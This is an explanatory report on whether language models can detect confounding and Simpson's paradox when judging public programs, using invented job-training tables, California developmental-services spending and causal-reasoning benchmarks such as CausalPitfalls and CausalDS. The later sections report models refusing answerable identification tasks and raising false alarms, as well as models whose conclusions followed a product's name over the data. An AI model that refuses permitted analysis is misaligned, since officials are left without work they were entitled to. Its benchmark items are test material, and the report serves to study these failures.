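# Can Language Model Advisors Detect Confounding When Evaluating Public Programs?

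## Confounding and reversed totals in program data

Confounding distorts a comparison between a program's participants and nonparticipants when the two groups already differed beforehand in a way that also affects the outcome. A job-training program will look weak if it enrolls mostly people with poor job prospects and strong if it enrolls the most motivated applicants, whatever effect the training has. Officials now ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about such programs. A language model advisor is a language model, with or without tools for running code, that is asked to judge or estimate what a program achieved. If it relies on the raw comparison, it can get the size of the effect wrong, and sometimes the direction, because the overall difference between participants and nonparticipants can be the opposite of the difference within every subgroup.

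In a hypothetical example, an agency runs a training course for unemployed people. Of the 2,000 people registered with it, 1,000 enroll and 1,000 do not. A year later, the agency counts how many have jobs.

| Invented figures | Trainees in work | Others in work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | +10 points |
| Recently unemployed | 160 of 200 (80%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | +10 points |
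| Total | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | −14 points |

The course appears to help both groups in the two rows above the bottom one, but appears to do harm in the bottom row, which combines them. The long-term unemployed find work less often with or without training, and they make up 80% of the trainees but only 20% of the people who weren't trained. The bottom row therefore compares trainees who mostly had poor job prospects with untrained people who mostly had good ones.

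The usual remedy is stratification, which means comparing trainees with non-trainees inside each subgroup and then combining the results. The combination uses the adjustment formula:

Σ P(Y | T, z) P(z)

Y is having a job, T is training status and z is the subgroup. P(Y | T, z) is the job rate among people with that training status in that subgroup, P(z) is the subgroup's share of all 2,000 people, and the sum is over the subgroups. Each subgroup has 1,000 members, so P(z) is 0.5 for each. With training, the formula gives 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60. Without training, it gives 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.50. The adjusted effect is a gain of 10 percentage points.

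The crude figure comes from the same job rates with the wrong weights. It weights the trainees' rates by the trainees' own mix (0.40 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.48) and the others' rates by theirs (0.30 × 0.2 + 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.62). The share of long-term unemployed people is 60 percentage points higher among trainees, and a long-term unemployed person is 40 points less likely to find work, so the difference in mix alone puts the trainees 0.6 × 40 = 24 points behind. The course adds 10 points, which makes the crude difference −14 points.

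Simpson's paradox occurs when an association in the total disappears or reverses inside every subgroup. Edward Simpson described it in 1951, and Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed related effects around 1900. It also occurs in data on real training programs. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) describes data on the National Supported Work experiment, a government-funded program, in which participants earned less than non-participants overall. Among Black people, however, participants earned more than non-participants, and the same was true among everyone else. Black people had lower incomes to begin with and joined at a higher rate.

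Full reversals are probably rare. *Simpson's Paradox* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) cites simulations in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables contained one, though real data need not resemble random tables. But most of the harm from confounding occurs without a reversal, so an advisor that checks only for reversals will miss most of it. If the agency had enrolled 600 long-term and 400 recently unemployed people, with the same job rates in every cell, the overall job rates would be 56% with the course and 54% without it. The course would seem to add 2 percentage points when it really adds 10, and nothing in the table would look odd.

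### The same numbers with a different history

The same numbers could have come about differently. Suppose the agency had more applicants than places and chose the 1,000 trainees by lottery. The table now splits people by whether they were still out of work at month three, while the course was running, instead of by how long they had been unemployed beforehand. Trainees stop looking for jobs during the course, so 800 of them were still out of work at month three, compared with 200 of the other applicants.

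With this history, the total is right. The lottery made the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so the 14-point gap a year later is the effect of the program, which left fewer people employed, presumably because trainees missed three months of job openings. Stratifying by month-three status hides that loss because it compares delayed trainees only with non-trainees who were also out of work, which leaves out the harm done by the delay.

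There is a second fault in the stratified comparison. A non-trainee who is still out of work at month three has searched and failed. A trainee who is out of work may simply have been in class. The two are different sorts of people, and this alone can produce the whole ten-point advantage. Suppose half of each group is easy to place and half is hard to place, and the agency has no record of which is which:

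| Invented figures | Trainees in work at month twelve | Others in work at month twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Out of work at month three, easy to place | 170 of 300 (57%) | nobody in this group |
| Out of work at month three, hard to place | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| In work at month three, easy to place | 160 of 200 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| In work at month three, hard to place | nobody in this group | 160 of 300 (53%) |

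These counts add up exactly to the original table. Wherever trainees can be compared with similar non-trainees, the two groups do equally well, so training has no further effect once month-three status is fixed. Yet comparing people by month-three status alone puts trainees 10 points ahead in both halves. A legitimate split would have been by how easy people were to place at the start. Trainees then do 14 points worse in both the easy half (66% against 80%) and the hard half (30% against 44%), the same gap as in the total.

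The same table can support either expanding the course or closing it, and nobody can tell from the table alone which is correct. This does not depend on picking convenient numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any data that arise when the third variable is a prior cause could also have arisen when the program changes that variable. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl credits the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with the first realistic demonstration. In 1981 they applied one set of figures to a medical setting and an agricultural one. In the medical setting, the third variable was the patient's gender, and the separate tables gave the right answer. In the agricultural setting, it was the plant's height, which the "treatment" itself affected, and the combined table gave the right answer.

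Pearl proposes a game to check the claim. A challenger picks a causal story, generates data that contain a reversal, and tells the analyst the story but not the numbers behind it. The analyst decides from the story whether to trust the total or the subgroups. The challenger then runs a simulated randomized trial on the same artificial population and compares the result with the analyst's choice. Pearl argues that an analyst who reads the story correctly will win every time, whatever numbers the challenger chose.

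Finding reversals faster does not help an analyst choose suitable variables. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that scan tables with millions of records for reversals. In the paper's real datasets, 20.3% to 47.8% of the reversals were redundant, meaning they described the same underlying pattern through a different column or an equivalent subset of records. The algorithms are useful for an analyst with a large file, but a reversal is an arithmetic fact about the file. Teng and Lin's software, which splits data into comparable subgroups for people without training in causal inference, works only if the user supplies suitable variables and leaves out unsuitable ones.

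### Terms and research designs

A confounder is a factor that influences both who receives a program and the outcome, such as length of unemployment in the first version of the example. A mediator is a factor that the program changes and that then affects the outcome, such as month-three status in the lottery version. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the program's effect from the estimate.

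A collider is a factor that two others influence, and adjusting for it can create a false association between them. In Pearl's example, two coin tosses are independent, but once a witness reports that at least one came up tails, anyone who learns that the first was heads knows that the second was tails. Month-three status is a collider as well as a mediator, since both the course and a person's employability affect it, and adjusting for it produced the false ten-point advantage.

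The adjustment set is the collection of variables that an analysis holds constant to compare similar cases. Pearl's back-door criterion tests whether a given set is sufficient. The analyst draws the assumed causes as arrows between variables. The set passes if it contains nothing that the program affects and blocks every path between program and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the program. These paths account for differences in outcome that would exist without the program. Adjusting for a confounder blocks its path, whereas adjusting for a collider opens a path that was already blocked.

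It is therefore not always safe to adjust for everything recorded before a program. In a hypothetical training program, applicants could attend an information evening before enrolling. People who lived near the training center were more likely to attend and, separately, more likely to enroll. People in good health were more likely to attend and, separately, more likely to find work. If those are the only links, attendance is a collider, and adjusting for it adds a bias that the raw comparison did not have. It can be mistaken for a confounder because it comes before the program and predicts both enrollment and employment.

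Unmeasured confounding is distortion from a confounder that the data do not record, so adjusting those data cannot remove it directly. The job-training table shows how uncertain this can leave the effect of a program. Suppose an evaluator knows nothing about why people enrolled. Among the 1,000 trainees, 480 found work. If the other 1,000 had also trained, anywhere from none to all of them might have found work, so training everybody would have led to between 480 and 1,480 people in work. By the same reasoning, training nobody would have led to between 620 and 1,620. The effect therefore lies between a loss of 57 percentage points and a gain of 43. Narrowing that range requires an assumption or a better design, not just data on more people of the same kind.

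Overlap requires comparable people both inside and outside the program. If every long-term unemployed person had enrolled, the formula would still require the job rate of long-term unemployed people without training, but there would be no such people to count. Software often fills this gap by extrapolating from the recently unemployed, without warning the user.

Identification is the argument that a causal effect can be learned from given data under stated assumptions, and estimation is the calculation of the effect once someone accepts that argument. In the first version of the example, the identification step is the claim that only length of unemployment affected both enrollment and later employment. The estimation step is 60 minus 50. An estimation error is easy to find by redoing the subtraction, but an identification error can't be detected from the result.

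Evaluators have a few standard ways to identify a program's effect. A randomized trial assigns places by chance, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time among participants with the change among non-participants, and assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the program. Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below an eligibility cut-off, such as an income limit, and assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at that point. An instrumental variable, such as a randomly mailed invitation, shifts participation, shares no causes with the outcome and affects the outcome only through participation. Selection on observables, which some benchmarks call conditional exogeneity, assumes that the recorded variables capture all confounding. Stratification in the first version of the example relies on this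 last assumption, which is the hardest for an outsider with only a spreadsheet to check.

Randomization also prevents reversals in a well-run trial. If chance assigns the places, each subgroup makes up about the same share of trainees as of non-trainees, so the two sets of weights in the crude figure nearly match and the total must fall between the subgroup results. This holds only for subgroups that existed before the lottery. Month-three status came after it, so the lottery version could still produce a reversal.

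### Spending on developmental services in California

Real public data contain reversals too. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China, yet within every age group it was higher in China (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A case closer to program budgets comes from California, where the Department of Developmental Services funds support for people with autism, cerebral palsy and similar conditions. Some years ago, an analysis of average spending led to an allegation that the department favored White non-Hispanic clients over Hispanic ones. Legislators and managers asked a statistician, Stanley Taylor, to investigate. *Simpson's Paradox* (Taylor and Mickel, 2014) later presented a teaching sample of 1,000 client records, altered to protect privacy. Average yearly spending in the sample was as follows.

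| Age | Hispanic clients: average (number) | White non-Hispanic clients: average (number) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | $1,393 (44) | $1,367 (20) |
| 6–12 | $2,312 (91) | $2,052 (46) |
| 13–17 | $3,955 (103) | $3,904 (67) |
| 18–21 | $9,960 (78) | $10,133 (69) |
| 22–50 | $40,924 (43) | $40,188 (133) |
| 51 and over | $55,585 (17) | $52,670 (66) |
| All ages | $11,066 (376) | $24,698 (401) |

Overall, the department spent less than half as much on the average Hispanic client as on the average White client, but in five of the six age groups it spent slightly more. In the 18–21 group it spent $173 less, so the data don't quite meet the strict definition, which requires every subgroup to reverse. Spending rises steeply once people leave their parents' homes, and half of the White clients were 22 or older, compared with 16% of the Hispanic clients. Applying the adjustment formula with the combined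 age mix of the two groups gives about $18,480 for Hispanic clients and $17,975 for White clients. This changes a gap of $13,632 in favor of White clients to one of about $500 in favor of Hispanic clients.

Taylor and Mickel concluded that discrimination did not exist, which is more than the table can support. Age plainly accounts for most of the raw gap, and an official who acted on the bottom row would have been badly misled. But the file holds only age, gender, ethnicity and spending. It doesn't include diagnosis, severity or where people live, and where people live greatly affects cost. The Alta California Regional Center (2025), one of the 21 nonprofits that buy services with the department's money, reports annual costs of about $7,000 for a client living at home and about $198,000 for one in supported living, where White clients are over-represented. An analyst asking about fair treatment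 might want to hold residence constant if families simply prefer different arrangements. But if some families end up at home because nobody told them about the alternative, residence is part of the disparity, and holding it constant would hide that part.

The best-known case of Simpson's paradox has the same difficulty. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and about 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programs, yet most departments showed no significant bias against women. Department is a mediator, since sex influenced where people applied and some departments were harder to get into. Adjusting for it is correct if the question is whether admissions committees treated women differently, but a mistake if the question is about the whole gap in women's chances, including the influences on where they applied. The choice of variables to adjust for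 therefore depends on the question as well as on the causal story.

The California argument continued after the age adjustment. Public Counsel's *Examining Racial and Ethnic Inequities Among Children Served Under California's Developmental Services* (2022), a report by a pro bono law firm that represents such children, analyzed ages 0 to 2 and ages 3 to 21 separately. In the older group, Hispanic children received 66% of what White children received in 2018–19 and 80% in 2020–21. Those figures exclude children who received no services, which can change the ratio. At the San Andreas regional center, the ratio is 61% across all eligible children and 52% among those served, partly because a larger share of Hispanic children than White children there received any services.

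The age band is also a weakness. The California Department of Developmental Services' *DDS Comprehensive Dashboard Methodology* (2024) warns that bands as wide as 3 to 21 combine people with very different needs, so group differences may reflect different shares of younger and older clients. This happens in Taylor and Mickel's sample, where average spending on Hispanic clients is no more than 2% below that on White clients in any of the three cohorts between ages 6 and 21. When the three cohorts are merged, the Hispanic average drops to 88% of the White average ($5,127 against $5,797) because a larger share of the Hispanic clients are young children. Some of the shortfall that Public Counsel found could have the same cause, but nobody can work out how much from bands that wide.

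### Whether every reversal is a case of confounding

Pearl regards Simpson's paradox as resolved. He argues that people are surprised because they read the percentages causally. Read that way, a reversal is impossible, because an action that raises the chance of an outcome in every subgroup must also raise it in the whole population, unless the action changes the subgroups' relative sizes. The philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues think the surprise is about arithmetic. They give the example of two bags of marbles. In each bag, the big marbles are more often red than the small ones, but when the bags are combined, the small ones are more often red. People find this strange even though it involves no cause and effect.

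Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, take a position between the two. They accept the marbles as a valid but weak counterexample, since chance alone would sort marbles that unevenly less than once in a million tries. Their own counterexamples are causal. One concerns total cholesterol, which adds together a harmful and a protective kind, so its link to heart disease can appear or vanish depending on what the analyst holds fixed. This happens because the variable is badly chosen, not because of a confounder. They concede that confounding is probably the most common and most important source of reversals.

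Some of this disagreement is about what "confounding" means. In the narrow sense, confounding requires a common cause, so the lottery version of the job-training table shows a reversal without confounding. Dong and colleagues, following Pearl's textbook usage, also count mistakes with mediators and colliders as confounding. The choice of definition makes only a modest practical difference to someone judging a program. An advisor that answers "confounding, so trust the subgroups" to every reversal will be right in most textbook cases but wrong about the lottery.

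They also discuss a discrepancy that can be mistaken for a sign of confounding. In a medical example with the same mix of men and women in both arms, the odds ratio for death (the odds with treatment divided by the odds without) is 6.0 among men and 3.9 among women, but 2.75 for everyone together. Nothing is wrong with the comparison, because odds ratios do not average the way differences in percentages do. In the same data, the difference in death rates is 30 points for men and 20 for women, and the overall difference falls between them at 23. A model that warned of confounding here would be raising a false alarm, since neither the data nor the design gives any grounds for the warning.

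### The abilities an advisor needs

A model needs several abilities to handle a table like the one about job training, and it may have only some of them.

A language model advisor has to notice confounding without being prompted. An official is likely to bring only the bottom row, 48% against 62%, and ask whether the course works. The useful response is to ask how people came to be on the course. A test that includes the subgroup columns in the question, or mentions confounding in the instructions, doesn't measure whether the model would notice the problem unprompted.

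The model must next choose which variables to adjust for. It should adjust for length of unemployment before the course but not for month-three status, even though the two columns could contain identical entries. It has to work out the difference from how the data were collected, including what a column heading implies about when the entries were recorded.

Calculation is the easiest ability to grade, because a grader only has to check whether the answer includes +10. It may also be the least informative for a model that can run code. The same calculation, done correctly, also gives +10 in the lottery version, where the true answer is −14.

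Naming what is missing means saying which unrecorded factor could overturn the result and in which direction it would bias the estimate. For the first version, a useful answer would be that caseworkers may have offered places to the applicants who seemed keenest. Keen applicants find work sooner anyway, so the 10-point gain would then be too high. "There may be other confounders" is unhelpful because it is true of nearly every observational study.

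The last ability is declining to draw a conclusion when the evidence doesn't support one. If the table comes without an explanation of how people got their places or when the agency recorded the split, the model should answer that the effect could be +10, −14 or something else, and name the fact that would help decide. Tests of this ability need both answerable and unanswerable questions, because a model that always declines would pass a test made up only of unanswerable ones but would be no use to an official whose agency had assigned places by lottery.

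## Tests on simulated data with known answers

A tester has to know a program's actual effect to grade a language model advisor. Real records rarely show that effect, because nobody can observe how participants would have fared without the program. Simulation avoids this problem because the tester chooses the effect before generating the data.

A few lines of code could have produced the job-training table. The code creates 2,000 invented people and makes half of them long-term unemployed. It enrolls each long-term unemployed person with a probability of 80% and everyone else with a probability of 20%. It then gives the long-term unemployed a 30% chance of finding work and everyone else a 70% chance, and adds 10 points for anyone who trained. Researchers call such a set of rules a structural causal model. The tester knows the true effect is 10 points because the tester set it, but the advisor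 sees only the finished table. Because chance also affects who finds work, even a correct analysis of a table this size will often be two or three points off.

The drawback is that simulated people have only the characteristics that the test's designers thought of. The test therefore measures whether a model can recover the causal relationships the designers had in mind, and a flaw in the test can look like a flaw in the model.

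The early benchmarks of causal reasoning did not use data files. Leban, Saarinen and Sun note in *CausalDS* (2026) that CLadder (2023) builds its questions from templates and includes the probabilities needed to answer them. Corr2Cause (2024) tests whether models confuse correlation with causation, according to *RAudit* (2026), and doesn't cover Simpson's paradox. Both are now mainly of historical interest for this report, since a model can do well on them without analyzing a dataset.

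### CausalPitfalls

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CausalPitfalls, a benchmark that gives models data. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2026, but the ten models it covers date from 2025 or earlier.

The benchmark has 15 challenges in six categories: confounding, experiments, "what if" questions, mediation, working out what causes what, and applying results to new populations. Each challenge has five versions of its question and five simulated datasets (75 in all), each with more than 500 records. One of the Simpson's paradox datasets records each patient's age group, whether they took a drug and whether they recovered. The drug looks helpful overall but is harmful among both young and old patients.

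The five versions of the question differ in how much help they give. For Simpson's paradox they run as follows:

| Level | What the question tells the model |
|---|---|
| Very easy | Names the confounder, says to adjust for it by stratification or regression, and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present |
| Easy | Names the confounder, says to consider its influence, and mentions Simpson's paradox |
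| Medium | Says to account for relevant confounders, without naming any |
| Hard | Mentions "potential confounders" |
| Very hard | Asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome |

Each model answered in two ways. In direct prompting, it read the raw records and had to reply without running code. In code-assisted prompting, it saw the column names and the first ten rows, wrote a Python script, and then interpreted the output.

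Code made a large difference to scores on confounding, at least for the better models. The confounding score averages the results of two challenges, Simpson's paradox and selection bias. In the selection-bias challenge, two unrelated diseases appear related because the data cover only hospital patients. The table gives the scores of five of the ten models, without and with code.

| Model (release year) | Simpson's paradox | Selection bias | Confounding category | All six categories |
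|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (2025) | 47% → 76% | 36% → 48% | 41% → 62% | 41% → 43% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 26% → 62% | 9% → 32% | 17% → 47% | 25% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 34% → 56% | 6% → 18% | 20% → 37% | 24% → 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 30% → 47% | 7% → 18% | 19% → 33% | 26% → 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 24% → 9% | 4% → 7% | 14% → 8% | 14% → 13% |

Code raised the confounding score of OpenAI's o4-mini by 21 points but its overall score by only 2, because it did worse with code on some other challenges. For example, its score on deciding which of two variables causes the other was 41% without code and 23% with it. The smallest models wrote scripts that crashed. When Du and colleagues gave them one chance to fix an error, Mistral 7B (2023) went from 8% to 18% overall, while o4-mini gained only 2 points.

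Scores fell steeply as the hints were removed. Without code, o4-mini's average score across all 15 challenges fell from 61% on the very easy questions to 18% on the very hard ones, compared with a fall from 57% to 33% with code. An earlier version of the paper gives similar results for GPT-4o (2024), which dropped from 34% to 9% without code and from 50% to 12% with it.

An official who asks "Did the course help people find work?" is asking the very hard version of the question. The very easy version would be something like "Adjust for length of unemployment by comparing people within each group, and tell me whether Simpson's paradox is present." Anyone who can write that has already decided what to adjust for, which is the difficult part, and needs the model only for arithmetic. So the officials who most need help would have got the worst answers from these models, and they would not have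 learned from the reply that they could have asked a better question. A statistician demonstrating the same model could also give a misleading impression of it, because they would put the hints into the question without noticing.

### What a low score means

Du and colleagues' graders awarded points for the parts of a good answer, which vary a lot between challenges. The 18% score therefore doesn't mean that the confounder was missed 82% of the time.

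The grading criteria for Simpson's paradox are close to what an official would care about. An answer gets full credit if it acknowledges the confounder, describes the relationship within the subgroups correctly and states that the overall relationship is misleading. It gets partial credit for noticing the discrepancy without adjusting properly, and no credit for relying on the overall relationship alone. A low score here mostly means that the model missed or mishandled the confounding, although a model working without code might also have miscounted several hundred rows.

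Other challenges require much more. For full marks on estimating an effect, an answer must define the quantity being estimated, identify the true confounders, leave out irrelevant columns, use a suitable method, come close to the right number and report its uncertainty. It must also run at least one diagnostic check and discuss the method's limitations. A model could adjust for the right variables, get the right number and still lose points for omitting the diagnostic check. The selection-bias rubric likewise requires a stated independence assumption and a valid method of correction, so a model that only warned against trusting hospital data would not get full credit. Du and colleagues also limited every answer to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which leaves little room to cover all of these requirements.

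The very easy question on Simpson's paradox asks for adjusted rates, 95% confidence intervals and a recommendation, but the very hard one asks for none of them. If the same is true of the other challenges, some of the drop in average score from 61% to 18% came from models leaving out things that nobody had asked for. The drop is probably too large for that to explain all of it, but the averages don't show how much came from missed confounding.

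The grading seems sound for confounding. GPT-4o graded the answers, and three doctoral students in statistics checked it by grading 150 of them by hand. Its marks differed from the students' average by 11 points out of 100 overall and by 8 in the confounding category, which is small next to a 43-point fall. GPT-4o's grading would be a weak measure of performance on "what if" questions, where the difference was 15 points and the average score was only about 12%.

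A more serious limitation is that Du and colleagues assume the stratifying variable is always a confounder, so in their data on Simpson's paradox the subgroup results are always correct. A model could earn most of the points by choosing the subgroup result every time, but it would then fail on the lottery version of the job-training table. The example dataset also has only three columns, so even without a hint there is only one variable to adjust for. Two challenges outside the confounding category are a little more like real program data because they mix true confounders with irrelevant columns. In one, exercise and age affect both who takes a sleep supplement and how well people sleep, while coffee, late-night television and income are irrelevant. With code, o4-mini scored 53% on that challenge.

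### A renamed drink and the Dutch research grants

Du and colleagues also describe two failures outside the scored benchmark. In the first, they simulated data on 200 people's consumption of a drink, their health, their lifestyle and their awareness of health issues. The drink improved health in one dataset and harmed it in the other. They presented each dataset twice, once with the drink named "HealthPlus" and once with it named "UltraSugar".

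GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that the drink was beneficial when it was called HealthPlus and harmful when it was called UltraSugar, whichever dataset they had. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four cases, regardless of the name. Each model was right in two of the four cases. Background knowledge about sugar is reasonable evidence in ordinary life, but the models were asked what these data showed. Public programs often have hopeful names too, and an official would want to know whether a model's conclusion would change if the program had a different name.

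The second failure involves real data from a 2015 study of research grants in the Netherlands. Men had a higher success rate than women, and Du and colleagues asked the models whether the figures showed a bias in favor of men. Every model's answer either attributed the gap to gender bias or mentioned Simpson's paradox.

The data did not statistically support either of the models' answers. Simpson's paradox would require women to have applied disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines, and they had not. Some disciplines favored men and others favored women, by amounts consistent with chance. Medical sciences showed a significant difference when tested alone, but testing every discipline separately should occasionally produce such a result by chance. This doesn't prove that the committees were fair, since a modest bias could be hard to detect within a single discipline.

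Bringing up Simpson's paradox here was a false alarm. The main benchmark can't measure how common such mistakes are, because all of its datasets for Simpson's paradox contain the paradox. A model trained to do well on it might learn to report reversals in every dataset. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) also found false alarms in written cases without data, where a version of Claude Haiku rejected 60% of valid claims about simple associations.

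### Tests of models from 2026

Nobody appears to have published CausalPitfalls scores for models released in 2026, so the benchmark's results can't show how well current models handle confounding. Several newer benchmarks cover recent models, but each tests something slightly different.

Leban and colleagues' CausalDS is the closest test of this question. Each simulated dataset comes with a short story that explains what causes what, including any important factor missing from the data. When the confounders were in the data, the twelve models gave the right kind of answer about 95% of the time on average, on both an ordinary exam and a harder one. This is much better than any result in CausalPitfalls, but the models had already read about the confounding in the story.

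The models differed much more when the data were insufficient to answer the question and the model should have declined. On the ordinary exam, GPT-6 Astra (2026) failed to decline in 4% of such cases and Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) in 48%. On the harder exam, the figures were 0% and 15%. The ordinary exam had only about 16 of these cases, which each model attempted three times, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

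Many of the mistakes involved instrumental variables. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and an unrecorded property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument for irrigation, but without further assumptions it can't be used to estimate the average effect across all farms, which is the quantity requested in CausalDS. An economist might reasonably assume, for example, that irrigation has the same effect everywhere, and give an estimate. CausalDS would count that as an error, so some of these failures are less serious than they look. In another structure where the right answer was to decline, ten of the twelve models did so more than 92% of the time.

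Some models were too cautious. An effect can be identified despite an unrecorded confounder if the whole effect passes through a recorded mediator that the confounder affects only through the treatment. On 30 tasks of this kind, the average pass rate was 41%, ranging from 87% for GPT-6 Astra to 4% for Gemma 4 26B. Models failed largely because they refused to answer.

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVerify*, tested whether analyses that run without errors are correct. They generated 100 datasets for designs such as difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity, and asked seven models to write the analysis. The models were available between March and August 2026 and don't include the newest generation. Of the 426 analyses that ran, 66 (15.5%) failed, 40 because the estimate was off by more than half and 26 because they gave no usable estimate. This standard is generous.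 If the reference answer were 10, any answer between 5 and 15 would pass. With a tolerance of 10%, the failure rate was 27.2%.

Zhang and colleagues first scored the models' answers against the effect they had planted in the simulated data, and later against the estimate that a suitable method gave on the same data. These reference answers differed by at least 10% in 58 of the 100 datasets. The new reference answer and other changes to the scoring reduced the failure rate from 56.1% to 15.5%, but did not change the models' ranking.

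In an early trial, models from two different companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428. Their agreement would have reassured an official who asked a second model for confirmation. But CausalVerify leaves out matching and propensity-score methods, which are common ways to adjust for recorded confounders, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would choose the right columns to adjust for in a table like the job-training one.

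*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) let each model run up to 15 experiments to find out why a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, was performing badly. The model then had to recommend a fix. The table shows how often the fix worked.

| Problem in the data | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded variable looks like a cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
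| Confounding reverses the apparent direction of the effect | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| A selection process has filtered the records | 58% | 56% | 50% |

These figures probably understate how well the models recognized confounding. To count as a success, a fix had to achieve at least 90% of the best possible improvement, and the strongest models often found the right control but set it to the wrong level. But an official with last year's records can't run 15 experiments to check a suspicion. Simulated data can also show how much a model depends on its scaffold, the fixed instructions, tools and checks around it. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026), a model without a scaffold produced estimates uncorrelated with the true effects.

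### Whether newer models still need hints

The best evidence on hints for current models comes from a related problem. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked eleven models to write code that predicts how people would do without a program, so that an agency could give places to those who need them most. Past records include people who took part, so if the code learns from everyone's outcomes, people the program helped will look as if they never needed it. One solution is to learn only from people who did not take part. The task is to predict outcomes, not to judge whether a program worked, but it involves the same distinction between what happened and what would have happened otherwise.

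Zhang and Coston used simulated or altered records from child welfare, job training and health care, and wrote seven versions of each request. The simplest described only the general setting and the data. Another also explained in plain language how the program affects outcomes and when the agency would use the predictions. The fullest also specified the statistical target, the assumption and the procedure. The table shows how often the code targeted the right outcome.

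| Models and request | Child welfare | Job training | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, no hint | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Six older models, plain description | 51% | 51% | 57% |
| Five newer models, no hint | 23% | 78% | 2% |
| Five newer models, plain description | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The older group includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the newer group includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. With the fullest instructions, both groups scored at least 99%. The newer models still needed a hint in most cases, but the hint no longer had to be technical. An official with no training in statistics could write the plain description if they knew it was worth including.

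The 78% for job training may overstate the models' ability. The records come from the National Supported Work experiment, which is well known in causal inference research. Zhang and Coston altered the data to make it harder to recognize, but they suspect that the models' training data included discussions of the experiment. In child welfare, where they made up the records themselves, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded without a hint in 24 of 30 attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, and the other three newer models in a combined 3 of 90.

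Many responses mentioned the problem without solving it. In child welfare, 57% of the newer models' responses to the request without a hint explained that past decisions had affected the outcomes, then gave code that ignored this. Most of those responses (63 of 86) also warned that the code did not predict what would happen without intervention. An official who used the code's output without reading the explanation would not have learned of the problem.

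Even correct code depends on selection on observables, the assumption that no unmeasured factor affects both participation and the outcome. When Zhang and Coston told the newer models to learn only from non-participants, nearly all of the code was right, but only 21% of the responses named any assumption behind it, so most gave no warning about unmeasured confounding.

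## Tests against published policy studies

Published studies make a more realistic test than simulated data because their files have badly named columns and missing values, and the programs they cover have real rules about who took part. Researchers take a study, keep its question and usually its data, and remove the description of its research design. A language model then proposes a design, and a grader compares it with the original.

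If the invented job-training course were a published study, the model would get the 2,000 records and a description of the columns, and be asked whether the course helped people find work. The answer key would give selection on observables as the method, with an adjustment for length of unemployment. A model that simply compared 48% with 62% would fail, even if its arithmetic were correct. A good score only means that a model agrees with the published analysis, which could be wrong.

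### Choosing a design and its controls

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026), the most detailed test of this kind, scores the research design separately from the final estimate. It has 174 questions about 139 datasets, with 120 questions taken from 73 political science papers and 54 from three textbooks on causal inference. In the identification part of each answer, the model names the research design, treatment, outcome, control variables and exact quantity to estimate, plus details such as the cut-off in a regression discontinuity. In the estimation part, it gives an estimate and a standard error. The model tested was GPT-5.3, which is older than OpenAI's GPT-6 series. It could run Python code on the data.

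GPT-5.3 named the right broad design in 81% of questions but got the whole identification part right in 38%. The counts of wrong controls in the table are calculated from percentages that Sawarni and colleagues report.

| Design in the answer key | Questions | Right design | Wrong controls | Everything right | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 63 | 19 | 40 | 9.7% |
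| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 42 | 1 | 5 | 21.0% |
| Selection on observables | 40 | 16 | 20 | 12 | 4.0% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 50.1% |
| Randomized trial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| All | 174 | 141 | 51 | 66 | 13.5% |

The 38% score is harsh because one wrong entry fails the whole answer, and some entries depend on vocabulary. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 chose the right design but called the effect a "local average treatment effect" where the answer key has "conditional average treatment effect". Strictly, "local average treatment effect" is a term from instrumental variables, but economists often describe the effect at a cut-off as "local" too. The wrong label would not matter to an official who learned that the result applies to families close to the income limit.

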